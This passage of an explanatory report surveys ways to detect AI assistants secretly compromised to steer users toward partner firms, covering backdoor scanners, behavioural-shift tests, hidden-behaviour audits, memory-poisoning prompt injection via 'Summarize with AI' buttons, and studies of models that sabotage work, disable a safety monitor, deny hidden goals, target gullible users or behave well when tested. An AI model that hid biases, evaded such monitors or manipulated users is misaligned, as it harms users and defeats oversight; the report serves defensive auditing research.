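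A simulation could show how long such counts must run. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models act as companions to simulated children and young adults for 30 days, in 432 relationships. A judge scored the companion's safety from 0 to 4 each day. The share of relationships whose average score was still at or above the first day's fell until about day 20, then levelled off, so the researchers recommend testing for at least 20 days.

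Part of that fall comes from the measure itself, because a companion that scores 4 on the first day drops below its starting point on its first imperfect day, and its average can never get back to 4. The set-up would be more useful for testing a monitor. Researchers could plant the rule "when two options are close, prefer the partner" in an assistant, simulate six months with a thousand different users, and record when the monitor detected it.

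### A checklist for Carol's six months

A provider could combine the workable parts of these systems into a list to fill in after each of Carol's conversations. The list would keep counts, and a model from another company would read the conversations.

| What to record | What it would show for Carol | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm the assistant recommends, and for what | One shop six times, several other firms once each | Akpinar and colleagues tested the method on other behaviours |
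| The price of the recommended option and of the closest alternative | $25 more for the vacuum cleaner, $31 more for the flight | Untested, and chat logs often lack the prices |
| Changes to the assistant's saved notes | A new "preference" for a partner, if the tampering is in memory | *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* scored such changes after single conversations |
| Which firms pay commission to the same network | All twelve harmful choices favoured one network's partners | Untested |
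| The same counts for all users, grouped by request and model version | One bank gaining ground among savers with different needs | Khilar grouped accounts by their questions, not by the replies |
| For a random sample of requests, the reply without memory or with another search tool | Perhaps the cheaper flight in May | Khilar simulated random interventions on accounts, not on assistants |

Saved notes are the easiest item to check because software can compare them before and after each conversation, but changes in them are weak evidence of tampering. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* compared routine conversations with ones that contained a planted instruction. For GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, the routine conversations did nearly as much damage to the assistant's memory. An investigator who found "prefers this shop" in Carol's notes would have to find out when it appeared and whether she had ever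 said so.

Her own list would look unremarkable for most of the six months. By the end of March it would contain a bank, a vacuum cleaner, an app and three orders from one shop, which could be any loyal customer's list. The commission records would link these choices, but honest assistants also recommend partners, so even a long run of partner recommendations would have to be compared with what similar users were told. Her list is therefore most useful when added to the pooled counts, which could reveal a bias in days instead of years, according to the earlier calculation.

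Before relying on the checklist, a provider could plant biases in a private copy of the assistant and see which ones the checklist finds. The provider should vary how the assistant justifies its choices, because a detector may learn one style of promotion and miss the rest. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) measures this by keeping the replies without advertisements fixed, having other models write the advertisements in new styles, and counting how many a detector still catches. For a compromised assistant, the provider would also need to vary the size of the bias and the number of partners, and run each version on months of simulated or replayed requests.

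## Testing the assistant itself for hidden behaviour

A provider can test its assistant before harm shows up in users' conversations, either by questioning it directly or by inspecting its weights. An outside auditor with enough access can do the same. When questioning the assistant, the tester can choose the questions, repeat them and change one detail at a time. Automated software could collect thousands of shopping recommendations in a day, while Carol gets about three a week. The main difficulty is that a compromised assistant may treat a tester differently from Carol.

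### Comparing the assistant with a trusted version

If the provider still has an earlier version of the assistant that it trusts, it can send both versions the same questions and look for a difference. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a sequential test for this. Software scores each reply from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxic language, and a small neural network bets on how the two versions' scores will differ. The bettor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each question, the test multiplies that wealth by

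(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here *b* is the trusted version's score, *b′* is the current version's score, φ is the network's output (always between −½ and ½), and ε is a tolerance that the tester sets. The network learns only from earlier questions. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, however many questions that takes. If the two versions behave alike, no way of betting makes money on average, and the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. The logarithm of the wealth serves the same purpose as the running total in Wald's test, but the tester doesn't need to know beforehand how the versions differ.

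Richter and colleagues tried this on three small models after partly removing their safety training. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 questions, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of tests. It needed only about 100 questions to detect a large change in translation quality.

The test needs a tolerance because legitimate updates also change behaviour. Richter and colleagues measured how far Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when they changed only the sampling settings, which control how random the replies are, and used that distance (0.0038) as a strict tolerance. All five versions they had trained on unrelated tasks exceeded it and set off the alarm. One of them had become more toxic than a version trained to refuse less. So an alarm shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but a legitimate update can change it more than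 a deliberate alteration does.

The same test could look for a bias towards firm X, by scoring a reply 1 if it recommends X and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the trusted version recommends X 20% of the time and the current one 30%, independently of each other. Only the current version names X on 24% of questions, and only the trusted one does on 14%. The best bet multiplies the wealth by 1.26 in the first case and by 0.74 in the second. Its logarithm then grows on average by

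0.24 × ln 1.26 + 0.14 × ln 0.74 ≈ 0.013 nats per question.

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the test needs 4.6 nats of evidence, or about 350 questions. That is twice as many as Wald's test needed, because the tester now also has to sample the honest rate. If the two versions agree on every question except where the bias changes the answer, each disagreement is much stronger evidence and the test needs far fewer questions.

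| How the two versions' answers vary | Current version names X in 30% | Current version names X in 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 350 questions | 30,000 questions |
| Identically, apart from the bias | 66 questions | 660 questions |

These figures assume ideal bets. A real network would need more questions because it has to learn how to bet, and searching 10,000 firms would triple the numbers again. Even so, software could send 90,000 questions in days, whereas finding a one-point bias in one user's history would take centuries.

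A tolerance makes small biases much harder to find, because it subtracts ε nats of evidence for every question. With independent answers, a one-point bias yields 0.00015 nats of evidence per question, so even a tolerance of 0.0038 would hide it however many questions the provider asks. The provider therefore has to choose between investigating every harmless update and allowing a small permanent bias in a beneficiary's favour.

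More recent tests have the simpler aim of checking whether a service still uses the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that detects when a company secretly substitutes another model. It kept to its false alarm limit on all 26 honest services tried and detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, for cents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) covers any change to the model, including further training and new hidden instructions. An outside auditor could run such a test every day to learn quickly if someone had altered the assistant.

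Honest services change often, so a detected change doesn't by itself show that an assistant is compromised. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that the configuration behind a single unchanged model name drifts and rotates through many distinct states. It also cites earlier work that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. A change detector is therefore most useful for establishing when a model changed, once other evidence has raised suspicion. If one bank's share of the assistant's recommendations starts to rise in March, an auditor can check whether the model also changed in March.

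Comparing the assistant with a trusted version won't reveal tampering that both share, as they would if somebody had compromised the assistant before launch. Another company's assistant is a more independent reference, although it may have learned from the same poisoned web pages or rely on the same rigged shopping search. It will also differ from the suspect assistant for many reasons unrelated to tampering, so the tester would need to allow for large differences before flagging a problem.

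### Comparing advice with and without a sales motive

Another way to avoid relying on an old version is to change the assistant's incentives and see whether its advice changes. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes a test based on this idea for online travel agencies. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays an agent instructed to maximise commission. It recommends a flight and hotel package to a simulated traveller and writes a short sales message. The test then replaces that message with a bare template that names the same package and states its price, commission rate and extras.

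A second model plays the traveller. It reads each message and rates how well the package fits, how much it trusts the message, and how risky and urgent the purchase seems. A fixed formula converts the ratings into a decision. It subtracts the package's price from its value, then adds an adjustment for the message of at most 5% of the budget. The traveller buys if the result passes a threshold. Liu used 143 cases close to the threshold, where a message could change the outcome.

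With Qwen-14B as the traveller, the sales message raised purchases by 7.7 percentage points. Twelve travellers bought only after the sales message, and one bought only after the template. With Llama-3.1-8B as the traveller, the rise was 3.5 points and not statistically significant, but a larger sample of 270 cases showed a significant rise of 3.0 points. Liu suggests that a company could state the number of extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions in a compliance report.

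However, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the commission. An agent with no commission would also write more persuasively than a template, and the template discloses the commission rate, which might put a buyer off. A better baseline would be the same agent instructed to serve the traveller. Liu's simulator includes that version, but the reported test doesn't use it. The result also depends on which model reads the messages, since the Llama traveller rated even the bare template as describing a very good fit.

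The test has a larger gap when applied to slow extraction. Both messages recommend the same package, so the test measures how hard the agent sells but not its choice of package. Liu acknowledges that the test does not estimate total steering. In May, Carol lost $31 because the assistant chose the wrong flight, and she would have lost the same amount if it had described that flight plainly.

A tester could check whether the assistant favours a seller by swapping the sellers' names. The tester gives it a mock catalogue with two nearly equal flights, one from an airline in a referral network and one from an airline outside it, and asks for a recommendation. The tester then exchanges the airlines' names and asks again. If the assistant is judging the flights themselves, it should recommend the same flight both times. Recommending the same airline both times shows that it prefers that airline.

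Asking the assistant to choose between closely matched firms would be a severe test of the rule "when two options are close, prefer the partner", because the tester can create as many close calls as needed. If asked 20 such questions about a given firm, an assistant with no preference would choose that firm all 20 times only about once in a million. Testing 10,000 firms this way would take 200,000 questions, with at most a 1% chance of falsely accusing even one firm.

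The swap has two weaknesses. Uncompromised assistants may also favour a familiar brand, so the tester still has to find out whether the favoured firms share a backer. The mock catalogue also replaces the real shopping search, so it can expose tampering in the weights or the hidden instructions but not in the search tool. The tester has to check that tool separately by comparing its results with the shops' own prices.

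### Searching for an aim nobody has named

The swap works only if the auditor already suspects biased shopping advice; otherwise, the auditor has to explore. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI agent does this. It used 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery, invented citations, attempts to make users emotionally attached, and secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests.

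Each behaviour appears in four models. The researchers trained two of them on sample conversations that showed the behaviour and two on invented documents that described it. They then trained every model to deny the behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

The auditing agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then wrote ten guesses about what it was hiding. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool.

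| Extra tool | What it let the agent do | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Write the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | Do the same by hand | 34.5% to 35.0% |
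| Petri transcripts | Read test conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adjust the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, the agent never used the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Some tools hindered the agent, such as honesty steering, which often led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

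Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had been trained on documents and weakly trained to deny its hidden behaviour, but in 22.2% when it had been trained on conversations and strongly trained to deny it. In the second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chatting alone. Somebody who wanted an assistant to favour partners would probably train it on sample conversations, so the models that were hardest to audit are likely the most relevant.

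Even these rates are generous, because the agent was allowed ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. But the agent used a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

None of the 14 behaviours involves a hidden commission. The closest may be a bias towards self-promotion, which the agent found reliably just by chatting, because it appears in ordinary replies. Carol's assistant misbehaves only when two options are close, and an agent that asked it about savings accounts would get a sensible answer and reason. The agent would have to ask many similar questions and count how often the assistant recommended each bank before it could include "prefers one bank" among its ten guesses.

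A more encouraging result came from some models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the models, but when it had them write the user's messages, the users they wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. With this method, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one model with the weaker denial training and 14 of 16 for another. The same method might reveal the targets of a model trained to exploit a certain kind of shopper.

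Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs on its own models before release. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two harmless versions. Petri, an automated program that holds test conversations with a model, produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

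The auditor classified all five assistants correctly, but the automated program on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always identified the sabotage, but its overall summaries omitted it, and its average scores for two of the saboteurs were similar to those of the harmless versions. The harmless versions also misbehaved occasionally, which obscured the sabotage. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts made it visible.

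That solution works only if a few transcripts are plainly incriminating. One saboteur disabled a safety monitor it was supposed to repair, and another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage. With slow extraction, the highest-scoring transcript might show only Carol's assistant recommending a shorter layover. Treutlein and colleagues expect the same problem with sabotage that looks like honest mistakes. They say auditors might then have to measure average performance instead of reading transcripts, but they have not seen their automated agents do this effectively. For a compromised assistant, the useful average would be each firm's share of recommendations, because a general misconduct score would stay low.

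### Looking for traces in the weights

Inspecting a model could in principle reveal a backdoor without anyone having to trigger it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft, which relies on models' tendency to memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. A model with a backdoor often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this output and scores each one as a possible trigger. The model tends to process a real trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output tends to become less random and include something it would otherwise be unlikely to say. The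 scanner then adds the ten highest-scoring strings to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 models with backdoors. In 41 of them, a code word made the model repeat a fixed hateful sentence, and the scanner caught 36. In the other six, a phrase giving the year made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 20%.

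Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a model available only as an online service. A provider can scan its own assistant, but an outside auditor usually can't. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading assistant is likely to have. Matsuoka adds that the method offers no guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

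The scanner would probably miss the rule in Carol's assistant. The rule has no trigger phrase, because it applies when two options are close, which the user can express in any words. Its effect is also slight, since naming one reasonable bank instead of another makes a reply no less random and hardly less likely. The scanner's last step also needs a way to measure the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, but nobody has supplied one for biased advice.

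The first step might still be useful by itself. If somebody trained the assistant on hundreds of conversations that recommend the same bank, it might reproduce some of them, and an investigator could notice the bank's name without finding any trigger.

That hope depends on whether the model memorised the examples, which it may not have done. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own. In their alternative, the auditor takes a second model that they believe is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but never sees the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that set off the backdoor or come close to it.

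The method produced a clear signal for all eight backdoored models in the study. One of them flirted with users who revealed acute emotional distress, so its trigger depended on the meaning of the prompt and the user's vulnerability. The gap between the models was nearly eight standard deviations above normal on prompts that revealed such distress, and about one on similar prompts that should not have triggered the backdoor.

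By the same logic, the method fails when the harmful behaviour is common. Ordinary prompts include many shopping questions, so the clean model would also learn the preference for partners, and the gap would vanish. Haselhorst and colleagues state that behaviour without a narrow trigger is out of scope. An auditor could remove shopping questions from the training prompts, but innocent differences between the two models' shopping advice would then also show up.

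Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoor to leave a smaller trace. In the most successful attempt, the most revealing group of prompts fell to 86th place out of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They count this as a failed evasion because the attacker gave up most of the backdoor. It might still succeed for slow extraction, since a rule that favours a partner in 13% of close decisions would earn money every week.

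Triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year, are hard to find even when the tester already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find them with that knowledge, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The trigger may also not be contained in any single message. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which it consisted of short strings scattered across a whole conversation.

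Matsuoka describes a way to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to recognise when it is about to misbehave, and reported an AUROC above 99% on models with planted backdoors. A provider could run such a classifier on live conversations. Matsuoka warns that it may not work on other families of models, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade it. It might also miss an assistant that chooses a partner's flight, because the model may not represent that choice as misbehaviour.

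Testing also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some simple kinds of model a backdoor that no feasible inspection can find.

### Giving the tester a past

All the tests that question the assistant can miss tampering that depends on a user's history. A tester normally starts with a new account, while Carol has months of conversations and saved notes. If the backdoor activates only when the notes describe a regular customer who rarely compares prices, the tester will see an honest assistant. If the tampering is a note planted in Carol's memory, the test account won't contain it.

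An outside auditor could create accounts in January, have software use them as ordinary customers would, and start the test in July. This needs no help from the provider and reproduces even details such as account age. But it is slow, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

A tester with access to the system could load a history instead. Treutlein and colleagues did a short version of this when they took single turns from real coding conversations and had each of their models write that turn again. For Carol, the provider would restore her notes and conversations as they were on the day in May, along with that day's fares, and ask for the flight a hundred times. It would then repeat the request with her notes and conversations removed, and again with a trusted version of the assistant.

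Comparing the answers would help to locate the tampering. If the assistant recommends the more expensive flight only when Carol's notes are present, the cause could be the notes or a backdoor that responds to them. Removing the notes one at a time would distinguish a planted instruction, whose effect should depend on a single note, from a backdoor that reacts to a general picture of the user. The tester would first have to rule out that the assistant was simply remembering Carol's complaint about long waits, as an honest assistant should.

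Using real conversation histories requires the users' consent, and the histories contain private information about both the users and other people. Volunteers may also differ from the users a compromised assistant targets, since someone who donates six months of conversations to an audit is perhaps more watchful than most. The suspect assistant may also have influenced the user's requests in a recorded history, so the tester should end each history just before the first recommendation in the category under test.

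Synthetic histories avoid the privacy problem and give the tester more control. A model can write thousands of them, including pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the user checks prices. Shen and colleagues simulated 30 days for each of their AI companions, and simulating six months would mainly cost more. The invented users may be too tidy or consistent, though. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and an artificial history gives it more signs of a test to detect. A tester could check for this by asking the assistant, or another model, to tell synthetic histories from donated ones. If the model can't, the synthetic ones are probably good enough for most purposes.

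The number of histories matters as well as their quality. If a compromised assistant exploits 2% of users, a random sample of 100 histories has a 13% chance of including none of theirs. The tester needs about 230 histories to be 99% sure of including at least one. The tester then has to question the assistant about each history often enough to notice that one gets different advice.

### Harm aimed at a few users

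An experiment has shown that a model can learn to target only 2% of its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use or theft. Most approved of responsible advice, but 2% were gullible or dependent and approved when the chatbot encouraged the urges. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them.

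Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the change, because the model's scores were the same as before the training. The change came from rewarding the model for approval, and nobody had tampered with it. But it was effectively a backdoor triggered by the user's personality, and somebody could presumably train one in on purpose.

Williams and colleagues also tried using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to hide failed bookings. Filtering with the judge stopped it from lying, but it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, which the judge was worse at recognising. A provider that uses its detector to correct the assistant may therefore train it to steer users in ways the detector misses.

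Averaging across users dilutes targeted harm in tests, just as it does in live traffic. If the assistant recommends firm X 30% of the time to 2% of users and 20% of the time to everyone else, a tester using the betting test would need about 740,000 questions to detect the difference in the overall rate. The tester would need 350 if they questioned the assistant only as a targeted user.

Testing groups of users separately recovers most of the loss. A tester could write profiles for 50 kinds of user, differing in age, income, trust in the assistant or shopping habits, and run the test on each. Allowing for 50 tests raises the number of questions needed to about 640 per group, or 32,000 in all. This works only if one of the groups roughly matches the people the assistant targets. The tester might get ideas for which groups to try by having the model write users' messages, as the AuditBench agent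 did.

The most sensitive comparison uses two copies of the same user that differ in a single trait. Williams and colleagues did this with their chatbot, and it replied to the gullible copy and the independent copy in clearly different ways. For Carol, the tester could keep her requests and budget the same in both copies and add to one a note that she always checks other shops. An honest assistant has little reason to recommend a different bank to someone who compares prices. If the assistant being tested does so, and the bank it recommends only to the less careful copy belongs to the same network as the phone company and the app maker, the tester has identified both the victims and the likely beneficiary.

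## What has been observed in deployed assistants

Researchers built nearly all of the compromised models described so far. In the closest case outside the laboratory, which Microsoft reported in February 2026, ordinary companies tried to plant promotional notes in the memories of other people's assistants.

### Promotional notes in memory

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, which the assistant then carries out. Microsoft found companies whose requests asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the place to go for some subject in future conversations. An assistant that complied would store this as though the user had wanted it. In the most aggressive cases, the request put a whole sales pitch into memory, including the product's features.

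Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The technique takes little skill because a free software package provides ready-made buttons for it.

Microsoft's researchers found the requests by examining links to AI assistants in email traffic, not by reading assistants' replies. They were looking into other kinds of prompt injection at the time, according to Microsoft's notes for a podcast about the discovery.

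A link like this is strong evidence of tampering by itself. It names the beneficiary and states what the assistant should do, so an investigator doesn't need a baseline or hundreds of recommendations. Looking for the act of tampering can be much easier than looking for its effects. But the email and chat searches that Microsoft recommends depend on words such as "remember" and "trusted source". A company could avoid these searches by putting the button only on its website, although web browsing records would reveal it there. It could also write "keep this site in mind", which a search for the usual words would miss even in browsing records.

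Microsoft didn't measure what happened to users. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, including one about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted note. The 50 requests were attempts, and nobody has published how many succeeded. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says several behaviours reported earlier no longer work in its Copilot assistant. Even a successful note might do little, since an assistant that trusts a company's blog won't necessarily recommend that company's products.

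The case also shows that biases can realistically benefit many unrelated parties, which makes pooling by firm much less useful. Each of the 31 companies wanted a different bias, and a button that reached a few hundred people would barely change a company's share of all recommendations. But the planted notes all tell the assistant to trust or prefer somebody, so a provider could search its users' saved memories for such wording, much as Microsoft searched the links, and then check whether the users had asked for those notes.

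### Later reports

After Microsoft's report, the web security company Reflectiz found similar instructions behind "Ask AI" buttons on live websites, including pages that compare a company with its competitors. Most such buttons are harmless, but a visitor to a comparison page is probably about to choose a supplier, so a planted instruction could influence a purchase almost immediately.

Companies also try to influence what assistants read. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors have noticed large amounts of promotional text aimed at AI tools. In a Cornell University experiment, a passage as short as 13 words was often enough to manipulate AI agents that research questions online. The moderators and editors could spot the promotion because it appeared on public pages they already looked after, but no volunteers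 monitor an assistant's private memory or shopping search in this way.

Other reports describe what attackers could do with memory. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered an analysis by the security company Forcepoint of how hidden text on a web page can become a "fact" that an agent still trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quoted a security specialist who made the same point about delay. By the time the assistant acts on the planted note, the attacker has no part in the conversation, so a reviewer who reads only that conversation won't see where the advice came from. Neither article reports harm to users.

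Assistants already send shoppers to bad sellers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The risky sites included some that impersonated real shops or sold knock-offs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

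These assistants were faulty, but there is no sign that anyone had tampered with them. Still, the test shows that outsiders can measure bad shopping advice without the provider's help if they have something to check it against. An outsider can find out that a shop is fake, but Carol's partner shops and bank were real, and the only evidence against them would be that a slightly better offer was available elsewhere.

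No public report seems to document an assistant that took value from its users over months. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because Microsoft found the planted notes while investigating something else, and no provider appears to have published a check of whether its assistant's recommendations secretly benefit someone.

### A million and a half separate conversations

Anthropic searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for a different kind of harm (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). The search was for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards.

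A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where these harms were unlikely, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm. Confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them would count as severe, for example. Opus then described the relevant behaviour, and software grouped similar descriptions. The researchers read summaries of these groups, so they could study patterns without seeing anyone's conversation.

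The rates below come from both the study and Anthropic's summary of it. The last column counts conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

| What Claude could have distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
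| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

At the severe rate for beliefs, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases daily. The last column probably leaves out many cases, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never go back to tell it.

The severe rates are also less certain than they look. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of people's, but that includes any conversations that one rated "moderate" and the other "severe". Severe cases are so rare that if Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe cases in the first row. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise estimates.

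Carol's conversations would probably pass. Under the study's rules, help with a low-stakes task has no potential to distort a user's actions. Giving a user biased information counts as a moderate distortion of beliefs, but Opus couldn't detect the bias in the flight recommendation from the conversation alone.

The study's data on dependence are more relevant to slow harm. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance, with users saying things like "I can't get through my day without you." A single conversation can show that a user already depends on the assistant, but not whether the dependence is growing or whether the user was just as dependent on someone else before.

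### What users' ratings show

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and doing so shares the conversation's text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

Users gave Claude below-average ratings when they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. These signs often included regret. For example, some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave Claude above-average ratings.

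So ratings fell only where users could tell something had gone wrong. In the bookshop experiment, too, people steered towards sponsored books were as satisfied as everyone else. Carol doesn't know about the better savings account, so a provider that relied on ratings would have no reason to look at her conversation.

Developers also use ratings to train assistants, often through a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies and had it choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering behaviour. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. Developers therefore can't assume that ordinary training will remove this sort of behaviour.

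### Why single conversations are not enough

The study can't show harm building up, because it doesn't link conversations that belong to the same person. Suppose 100,000 users each have 40 conversations a month, and one conversation in 6,000 is severe. The resulting 670 or so severe conversations could belong to 670 people who had one each, or to about 17 people whose conversations were all severe. The rate is the same in both cases, but the 17 people would need help much more urgently.

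Reviewing one week of conversations is also not enough. Carol had about nine conversations a week, and in at least 14 of the 26 weeks none was harmful, so a reviewer who read one full week would more likely than not see only honest advice.

Sharma and colleagues could follow changes within conversations, some of which ran to hundreds of exchanges. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs usually escalated, as users built on each confirmation from Claude. Those in which users handed over decisions or moral judgements were mostly stable. The researchers say privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying harm at the level of the user.

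Anthropic keeps the rated conversations for longer, so the researchers could compare them over time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift toward riskier topics didn't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, users had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people were giving feedback. A provider that noticed a bank's share of recommendations rising over the same year would face similar uncertainty, although it could ask the old and new models identical questions.

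### Nineteen longer histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer records, but from only 19 people. These people, or their families, said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They were recruited through an online survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

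The sample can't show how common such harm is, because everyone in it had reported harm. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They found flattering or affirming behaviour in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but without a comparison group it is unclear how far this exceeds the normal rate.

Long chat histories revealed behaviour that spanned conversations. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into many new conversations and kept revising it. The user had effectively built a persistent memory by hand. A reviewer would need the whole history to see that the user kept rebuilding the same character, because a single conversation would show only a strange opening message.

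The study's main statistics make less use of the long histories, because they cover the next few messages or the rest of the same conversation. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next three messages. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message, though this may be because people who were already attached to the chatbot talked to it for longer. Moore and colleagues did not test whether a monitor could have raised the alarm months earlier, but their logs would be well suited to such a test.

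The researchers also used an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to label every message in these real histories for 28 kinds of behaviour. In a 560-message check, it agreed with the human majority 78% of the time. The researchers then read every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. It was right about 69 of 81 suicidal messages (85%) and 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). Precision would be lower in ordinary traffic, because these histories were full of crises.

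People close to the user may notice things that the user doesn't. Of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 90 came from relatives, partners, friends and others who knew the affected person. They mentioned a loss of insight more often than affected people did, by 38 percentage points. This may be partly because relatives tend to report the worst cases. A family can see someone withdraw from friends or stop sleeping, but Carol's family would have no reason to wonder about her savings rate.

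### What people noticed within days

People can notice an obvious change in an assistant within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. By the company's account, it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, realised by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Meanwhile, users had been posting examples online.

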